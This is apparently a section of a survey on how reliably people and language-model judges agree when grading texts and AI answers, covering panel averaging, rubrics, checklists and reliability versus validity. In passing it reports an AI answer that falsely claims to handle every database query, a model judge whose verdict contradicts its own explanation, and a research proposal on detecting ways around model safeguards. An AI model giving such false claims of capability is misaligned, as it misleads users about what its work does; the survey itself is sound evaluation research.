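Many projects respond to low agreement by averaging several people's grades. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can help. Its 46 annotators graded documents from 0 to 4 by how well they served a search query, but the same arithmetic applies to grades of AI answers. Single grades had an alpha of 0.57, while the mean of at least three annotators' grades had a reliability of 0.80, which is the correlation to expect between the means of two separate panels.

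To see why the mean does better, treat each grade as the document's own value plus the annotator's deviation from it. An alpha of 0.57 means that differences between documents make up about 57% of the variance in grades, and deviations the other 43%. Averaging three independent deviations divides their variance by three, to about 14%. The documents' share is then 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.14), or 0.80. In general, if single grades have reliability r, the mean over k annotators has reliability

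kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Using seven annotators would raise it to 0.9, but adding annotators doesn't change any individual's judgment. Two annotators graded the same document within one step of each other only 77.8% of the time.

*TasteBench* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which untrained people tasted food. Individual tasters hardly agreed, with an alpha of 0.077, but the average rankings from two halves of the panel were similar, with a split-half reliability of 0.825.

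A panel's average preference can also be reliable even when people persistently disagree. Suppose 60% of people always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones. Large panels will consistently prefer short answers, but two people chosen at random will agree only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. The average is useful for comparing two models across a population, but it doesn't give a grader a rule for labelling the next pair.

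### Why the votes split

*Diverging Preferences* sorts the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 into ten causes. The researchers read samples of pairs on which annotators had preferred different answers, and could assign more than one cause to each pair.

| Cause | Example of the difference | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
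| Length | 356 words or 53 on necklaces | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste | Two nonsense-verse recipes for refried beans | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Schrödinger's cat with or without the physics | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | Rejecting physical punishment of pets or listing "acceptable" kinds | 16% | 0% |
| Supposed inability | Declining a garbled sum or trying to interpret it | 4% | 4% |
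| Refusing or complying | A video game about overthrowing the government | 5% | 4% |
| Style of refusal | Two ways of rejecting a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | An answer contains a mistake | 14% | 24% |

A manual could settle some of these disagreements by setting a word limit for simple questions, for example, or specifying that a request to play a part calls for acting rather than description. The researchers conclude that most of the disagreements reflect individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes, but the table only partly supports this. When votes split between one answer and a much longer one, length is a plausible reason, but the annotators may have split for another reason or chosen carelessly. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other on the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

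*Beyond Consensus* notes that people from different groups may read an ambiguous text in systematically different ways, so a split vote can come from both the text and the annotators.

Annotators' comments in the study of stories give more direct evidence that people weight qualities differently. They often noticed the same features, but some put clear narration above emotional immediacy and others did the reverse. Different weights can't fully explain the disagreement, though, because people who differed only in their weights would have agreed about each quality taken separately. One annotator favoured stories from reasoning models in 70% to 80% of comparisons on most of the individual qualities, while another favoured them in only 30% on engagement. Either the annotators saw the qualities differently, or their overall preferences influenced how they rated each one.

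### Experts choosing between research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recorded what experts said when they disagreed. Ten AI safety researchers judged 135 research proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, with about six minutes per proposal. They then discussed their differences in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared the choices implied by one researcher's scores with those of the two researchers in the other pair, so a researcher who merely gave in to a discussion partner would not raise the measured agreement.

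| Judgements compared | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |

Discussion did not help overall. Agreement rose only for judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence, and that rise, from 59% to 68%, could be due to chance because there were so few comparisons (76 and 65). Averaging the scores of two discussion partners didn't help either, with agreement at 57%. Averaging two scores adds little when the individual scores have so little signal in common.

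The finished benchmark has 92 pairs, and Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with its labels 77% of the time. These pairs are the clearest cases, in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. The estimate is also indirect. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the comparison combined scores from different researchers. On the 50 pairs that allowed a direct comparison, agreement was 83%.

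A language model sorted the 129 recorded disagreements by their main cause:

- Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise (23%)
- Different weights for importance, feasibility and novelty, or different ways of combining them (21%)
- A misreading by one researcher (17%)
- Earlier work that one researcher didn't know (9%)
- Confusing text (6%)
- Doubt about how far a proposal answered the prompt (5%)
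- Other causes (the remainder)

Some disagreements arise because a grader misread something or didn't know about earlier work. Disagreements over how well a technique will generalise are harder to classify. Graders can't settle them because nobody has run the experiment, but running it would settle many of them. Graders would still differ over how much weight to give each consideration. In one discussion, one researcher preferred a simple study of whether methods for getting around a model's safeguards leave detectable traces, because it was a sensible first step. The other thought it lacked novelty and preferred a different proposal. Each understood the other's reason, and they agreed to disagree.

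### Checklists for a pair of answers

A checklist might avoid such disputes by replacing the overall question with smaller ones. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers where the instruction was complicated or where length, polish or faulty reasoning could mislead a judge. Experts wrote a checklist of two to ten yes/no criteria for each instruction without seeing the answers. Two people used checklists to choose between the answers in 100 pairs. Their choices matched the benchmark's reference label 92.0% of the time with the experts' checklists and 61.0% of the time with checklists written by a language model.

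These figures measure accuracy against a reference. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the two people agreed with each other. Two people who each matched the reference on 92 of 100 pairs would agree on all 100 if they missed the same eight, but on only 84 if they missed eight different ones. At 61% accuracy, agreement could be anywhere from 22% to 100%.

A bad checklist can cause people to agree on the wrong answer. One prompt asks for code that converts every possible database query from one language to another, which isn't feasible. The experts' checklist requires an answer to admit this. The model's checklist requires particular software libraries and complete coverage, so it favours an answer that falsely claims to handle every query. Two careful people who followed it would both choose the misleading answer.

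The experiment shows that the source of the criteria matters a great deal. But it also had no group that worked without a checklist, so we can't tell how much the experts' criteria improved people's choices.

Even good yes/no criteria don't always determine which answer is better. For one pair of answers, the rubric required a real professional quarterback and a screenplay format. One answer was a screenplay about an invented player, while the other named a real player but wasn't a screenplay. The rubric didn't specify which failure was worse, so a model acting as judge counted the criteria each answer met. In another pair, both answers met every criterion, and the judge broke the tie with a consideration that wasn't in the rubric. Zhang and colleagues suggest marking some criteria as binding or giving them explicit weights.

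### Who sets the weights

With explicit weights, a program can add up a grader's answers to the criteria and pick the better response. Graders then don't have to state a preference, and can disagree only about the criteria. But fixed weights are not enough to bring near-perfect agreement. Schmidt and colleagues used their annotators' grades to compare the top five results of two search systems. Annotators answered four questions, such as whether a document fully met the searcher's need, and the same formula turned each annotator's grades into a preference for one list. Two annotators still preferred the same list only 72.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42.

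That is almost the rate at which Lv and colleagues' experts agreed without fixed weights. The comparison is loose, because the tasks differed and two automatic measures had disagreed on most of the search comparisons. But it suggests that a formula helps little unless the criteria are also checkable, so that people don't have to judge something like "fully met" before applying it.

One prompt in *RubricBench* asks what 120,000 in savings will be worth after 30 years, without giving an interest rate. One answer asks for the rate, and the other assumes 3% and calculates the result. The experts' checklist requires an answer to notice the missing rate, avoid a calculation based on a guess and ask the user for the figure. Graders could check all three points in the text and would nearly always choose the first answer. But a user who only wanted a rough idea might prefer to hear that 120,000 grows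 to about 291,000 at 3% a year. Another author could reasonably write a checklist that rewards a worked figure with its assumption stated, and graders using it would agree just as well, but on the second answer.

High agreement would therefore not show which rubric's author understood users better. Each author has already decided what makes an answer better, so the graders' labels no longer contain evidence about what people prefer.

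The choice of criteria can have the same effect as the weights. For *RubricBench*, a senior reviewer merged two people's drafts of each checklist and removed items that seemed subjective or ambiguous. Like the distinctions the Helsinki linguists left out, those items would probably have caused disagreement, but some may have been what users cared about most. Lv and colleagues found that a language model applying a general rubric written by people picked the experts' preferred report only 48.8% of the time, no better than a coin toss, though part of the failure may be due to the model.

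Developers can instead estimate the weights from people's choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model proposed criteria after reading examples of participants' choices, and a statistical model then found the weights that best predicted those choices. One rubric had 12 features, including length, format and unwarranted assumptions about the user. The method predicted 72.8% of the clear choices made by people whose data was not used in the fitting, compared with 59.6% for a language model that judged the answers directly.

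With this approach, the rubric's author doesn't choose the weights, but each fitted model still uses one set of weights for everybody. It would rank the two necklace answers the same way for the anxious buyer and for the person standing in the shop.

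## What happens when the rubric is changed

The better way to test whether checkable wording causes agreement is to change the rubric and keep the answers the same, or to ask the same graders several questions about the same answers. Comparing separate studies can't show this when their tasks and graders also differ. Röttger and colleagues gave randomly chosen groups of people different guidelines for labelling Twitter posts. Several newer experiments use language models as graders, so they measure agreement between models, or between models and people. A rubric change that helps a model may not help two people agree.

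### Two answer options or three

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared people's grades with those of three language models. Its benchmark has 2,593 criteria for 101 research questions, and graders mark each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Nine experts graded 303 reports written by AI research systems. Macro-F1 between the experts and the models, which averages their agreement on each answer option, was 0.53 to 0.57 with all three options and 0.72 to 0.76 with only two. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit makes grading more ambiguous without better separating good reports from bad ones.

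However, the two-option verdicts came from counting the models' "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", and presumably the experts' too. Merging two options can raise macro-F1 on its own. Two graders who label at random, but each use any given option as often as the other does, would score 0.33 with three options and 0.50 with two.

The published results allow a rough estimate of how much merging could contribute. The research systems' scores fell by 6 to 8 points when they lost partial credit, which implies that the models had marked about 14% of the criteria, by weight, as partially satisfied. Suppose an expert and a model each mark 57 of 100 criteria as satisfied, 14 as partially satisfied and 29 as not satisfied, and their verdicts combine as follows:

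| | Expert: satisfied | Expert: partially | Expert: not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: satisfied | 44 | 7 | 6 |
| Model: partially | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Model: not | 6 | 4 | 19 |

The two graders agree on 44 of their 57 uses of "satisfied" (0.77), 3 of 14 uses of "partially" (0.21) and 19 of 29 uses of "not" (0.66). The average of the three rates is 0.547. When "partially" is merged into "not", the rate for "satisfied" stays the same, and the graders agree on 30 of 43 uses of "not" (0.70). The average rises 19 points to 0.735, although neither grader has changed a verdict. This is about the same as the average rise in the study, so merging alone could explain that whole rise.

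Other measures rise much less in this example. The share of identical verdicts goes from 66% to 74%, and kappa from 0.40 to 0.47. Macro-F1 rises so much because merging removes the option the graders agreed on least. That option had counted for a third of the average.

Testing whether two options are easier would require graders to label the reports again with only those two. They might agree less than they do when their original labels are merged. Merging puts every partly satisfactory answer in the same category, but graders with two options have to choose the category themselves, and some will be more generous than others. A written rule that partial answers don't count would solve that problem.

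### Examples, context and separate questions

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested several rubric changes on two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The models graded school essays and responses to instructions, all of which people had graded in earlier projects. Only the models used the edited rubrics, so the results measure agreement between people and models.

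The study measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which is based on how often two graders put pairs of texts in the same order. It is 1 if they always do and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. Two graders can have a tau of 1 even if one is consistently stricter.

| Change to the models' rubric | Effect on tau, GPT-4o | Effect on tau, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion per request instead of all at once, essays | −0.04 to +0.05 | −0.01 to +0.06 |
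| One criterion per request instead of all at once, instructions | +0.30 | +0.28 |
| Context and three examples added to separate criteria, essays | +0.01 to +0.11 | −0.04 to +0.02 |
| Three examples added to separate criteria, instructions | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| Three examples added to an overall score, instructions | +0.05 | +0.11 |
| 10 to 18 examples cut to three for an overall score, essays | −0.05 to +0.02 | −0.01 to +0.01 |

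The ranges cover 13 essay criteria, or three essay assignments in the last row.

Asking about one criterion at a time made by far the biggest difference, but only for instructions. When the models had to answer all the yes/no questions about a response at once, their answers leaned heavily towards yes. Huynh and colleagues suspect that an early judgement influences the later ones, as a first impression may when people fill in a checklist.

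Context and examples helped GPT-4o on every essay criterion but did little for Llama. They also did little for the yes/no questions about instructions. The examples for instructions were probably less useful because they came with different questions, whereas the essay examples answered the same assignment as the essay being graded.

The effects of editing the models' rubric were all small compared with the difference between easy and contested texts. GPT-4o's tau was 0.79 for responses that three experts had given the same overall score, and 0.22 for responses that all three had scored differently.

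Sharma and colleagues also tested the effect of removing the examples that experts often put in brackets in their criteria. This lowered macro-F1 between the experts and a model judge by 1 to 4 points. They also had a language model expand each criterion to about 100 words, which lowered macro-F1 by 15 to 22 points. With two answer options, the expanded criteria gave a macro-F1 of between 0.51 and 0.56, barely better than random labelling.

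The instructions for this expansion explain much of the result. The model had to clarify vague terms, but also to "add any information that may be missing". A criterion that had required one fact could then require several, and a judge would fail reports that the experts had passed under the original wording. Longer criteria are not necessarily clearer, and these probably measured something different from the originals.

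### Judges who agree with each other but not with people

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether rewriting a criterion reduces disagreement about it, using five model judges from three companies. They broke existing rubrics into 75 criteria and found the ones on which the judges disagreed most. A language model then rewrote those criteria, using the disputed answers and the judges' reasons but no human labels. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other criteria in the same way.

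The three datasets contained news summaries (SummEval), medical conversations (HealthBench) and chats about a given topic (USR). Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses in advance and decided to count a rise in the judges' alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero.

| Dataset | Alpha among judges | Change (95% interval) | Agreement with people | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
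| SummEval | 0.577 to 0.646 | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | 0.501 to 0.494 | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | 0.375 to 0.362 | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | 0.681 to 0.659 | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | 0.659 to 0.685 | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | 0.730 to 0.735 | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

Agreement with people is measured by Kendall's tau for SummEval, macro-F1 for HealthBench and a rank correlation for USR, so the figures can't be compared across datasets.

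Only SummEval passed the test. Rewriting its control criteria left the judges' alpha almost unchanged, so the choice to rewrite the disputed criteria mattered. But the judges agreed no more with the experts than before. The drop on HealthBench is not significant after correction for the nine comparisons. HealthBench also could not easily show an effect, because the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of its items. Agreement among the judges on those items would have had to rise by roughly 0.3 to raise the overall alpha by 0.05.

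The result for SummEval illustrates the difference between reliability and validity. Labels are reliable if different graders give the same ones, and valid if they measure what the rubric is meant to measure. Suppose a summary lists the right facts in a sensible order but doesn't connect them, and judges disagree about whether it is coherent. If a new rule requires every sentence to refer back to the one before, the judges will agree that it isn't. But if the experts cared only about the order of the facts, that label is wrong.

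A rewritten criterion can raise agreement between judges without making their scores more accurate. Suppose 40% of the variation in each judge's scores reflects the quality experts have in mind, 20% comes from a misreading that all the judges share, and 40% is specific to each judge. The scores of two judges then have a correlation of 0.60, and each judge's scores have a correlation of √0.40, or 0.63, with the intended quality. If a rewritten criterion makes the judges share more of their misreading, so that the shares become 40%, 30% and 30%, the correlation between judges rises to 0.70, but each judge's correlation with the intended quality stays at 0.63.

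The correlation between the average of five judges and the intended quality even falls, from √(40/68), or 0.77, to √(40/76), or 0.73. Averaging divides the individual part of the variation by five but does not reduce the shared misreading. A panel can therefore be more accurate when its members make different mistakes than when they all make the same one.

While checking their judges, Han and Kim found two that made the same mistake. One HealthBench criterion is met only if a reply does not ask the user for more information. Both judges agreed that a reply consisting entirely of questions met it. One had correctly explained that the reply failed the criterion, then gave the opposite verdict. It is easy to check whether a reply asks a question, but the negative wording probably made it easy to confuse "yes, it asks" with "yes, it passes".

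Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear criteria, then using human labels or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean. Their experiment can't show what happens when criteria become checkable by simple programs. They had planned to use programs that look for repetition, cut-off endings, stray formatting and words copied from the source, but the model that sorted the 75 criteria found none suitable for these checks.

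### Several criteria for the same answers

Comparing agreement on different criteria is weaker evidence than rewording a criterion, but it keeps the answers and the graders the same. In Cochran (2026), *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, two model judges scored 26 answers to research questions on four criteria, each from 1 to 10. The correlation between their rankings was 0.81 for how well an answer connected findings from two or more papers, 0.65 for its organisation, 0.41 for its treatment of contradictory findings and 0.04 for how well the sources supported its claims.

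Cochran notes that agreement was highest on the most concrete criterion and lowest on the most holistic one, but that four criteria are too few to show that concreteness was the reason. The two systems that wrote the answers also differed far more in how they connected papers than in anything else, so that criterion was easier to judge. This advantage disappears if we look only at how the gap between the systems varied from question to question. The correlation is then 0.71 for connecting papers and about 0.3 for each of the other criteria, so connecting papers still stands out but groundedness no longer does.

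Cochran also had two annotators judge groundedness one claim at a time. For each of 100 claims from the answers, they decided whether the cited passage supported it. They agreed on 94, with a kappa of 0.81. This is below near-ceiling agreement, but it is high for a question that requires people to compare meanings.

A model judge at first agreed with the two annotators on only 54 and 50 of the claims, because a script had cut each cited passage to its first 1,500 characters. Given the full passages and the same question, the judge agreed with each annotator on 15 more claims, for totals of 69 and 65. In nearly all the remaining disagreements, the annotators called a claim supported and the judge called it partly supported.

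*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) reports how closely human raters agreed on 95 criteria for grading student answers. The students had to research a problem online and write a short response, such as a diagnosis or the arguments for and against a policy. Two to five trained raters graded each of the 631 answers.

Alpha ranged from slightly below zero to 1. It exceeded 0.9 for 11 criteria, though for three of these the raters apparently gave every answer the same label. All 11 come from the medical tasks and concern whether an answer names particular diagnoses, treatments or complications. On the same tasks, alpha for coherence was only 0.23 to 0.60. This is good evidence that people reading the same texts can agree almost perfectly on some criteria and disagree widely on others.

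But raters can still disagree when a rubric asks whether an answer names something. For one of the other diagnoses in the breathing task, alpha was 0.26 and the raters were unanimous on only half the answers. Raters may differ over whether a vague description counts as naming a condition, or some may miss the mention.

Model judges have similar trouble agreeing. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had two models apply 931 yes/no criteria to reports by three research systems. The models disagreed on 21.5% of verdicts overall. The rate was the same for criteria about whether a report mentioned something, and 27.9% for criteria that called for critical analysis. The same model was more generous in 452 of the 600 disagreements, so much of the disagreement seems to come from different thresholds for meeting a criterion.

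### Counting words and judging length

Length had the lowest agreement of the six criteria in another part of Rao and Callison-Burch's study, even though a program can count the words in a reply without error. They used 100 short chatbot conversations written by a language model, with labels assigned during the writing. Fifty of them were labelled a second time.

| Criterion | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.87 |
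| Satisfaction | 0.78 |
| Helpfulness | 0.78 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.62 |
| Specificity | 0.57 |
| Response length | 0.51 |

The description of the second round does not identify the annotator as a person or a model, and Rao and Callison-Burch warn against reading the figures as agreement between people. The ranking also puts length at a slight disadvantage, because four of the criteria use a form of kappa that gives credit for near misses on a scale, but length and factual accuracy do not.

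The wording of the criterion explains much of the disagreement. Annotators had to rate the reply as too brief, too verbose or just right, and the line between "too brief" and "just right" was especially hard to draw. Three sentences may be plenty for a simple question but far too few for a complicated one, so annotators have to judge what the user needs and can't rely on a word count.

A rule that replies must have between 50 and 200 words would bring agreement close to 100%, but graders would have to fail a good ten-word answer to a question about a date. The grades would become more reliable but less valid, as may have happened with the rewritten criteria for news summaries.

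Baumartz and colleagues' raters had the same difficulty in the four economics tasks, where they had to record how many comprehensible arguments an answer contained, up to four. All the raters of an answer gave the same number for only 11% to 29% of answers. To count the arguments, they had to decide where one ended and the next began, and whether each was comprehensible.

### Totals that agree more than their parts

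Splitting a judgement into criteria is supposed to make it more reliable. In Baumartz and colleagues' data, however, the overall score had a higher alpha than 66 of the 95 single criteria. These are the figures for the economics tasks, apart from a preliminary question about whether the student had made a serious attempt:

| Criterion | Energy saving | Pilots' pay | Moving a start-up | Wind park |
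|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Sound economic argument | 0.17 | – | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Number of arguments | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Arguments on both sides | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Clear conclusion | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Refers to the problem | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Overall score | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Baumartz and colleagues calculated the overall score by averaging each rater's answers to the criteria, rather than asking raters for an overall mark, so differences in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose two raters apply ten yes/no criteria to the same answer. One credits it with a clear conclusion and a reference to the problem but rejects two of its arguments, and the other does the reverse. They disagree on four criteria, but if both say yes to four of the other six, each has said yes to six in total and their scores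 are the same.

The size of the effect depends on how closely the criteria are related. Take k criteria that vary equally, each with an alpha of a, and let r be the correlation between the qualities they measure. If a rater's deviations on different criteria are independent, the total has an alpha of about

a(1 + (k − 1)r) / (a(1 + (k − 1)r) + 1 − a)

If ten criteria each have an alpha of 0.4 and the qualities they measure correlate at 0.3, the total score has an alpha of 0.71. Strong answers tend to do well on many criteria, so the real differences between answers add up while the raters' deviations partly cancel. If the qualities were unrelated, the total would be no more reliable than a single criterion. A rater who is strict on every criterion also reduces the gain, because deviations in the same direction don't cancel.

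Some of the agreement in this study comes from answers that gave raters little or no reason to disagree, such as those of students who submitted nothing. If a rater decided that a student had not made a serious attempt, all the other criteria automatically received the lowest value.

The result is therefore a poor argument for replacing criteria with an overall impression, since people who give overall scores directly don't necessarily agree well. In the instruction-following data that Huynh and colleagues used, three experts all chose the same score from 1 to 5 for only 26% of responses, and they chose three different scores for another 21%.

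A reliable total score can be enough to rank students or models, but it gives little information about which criteria an answer met. Two physicians could give a reply the same HealthBench score even if only one thought it told the user to call an ambulance.
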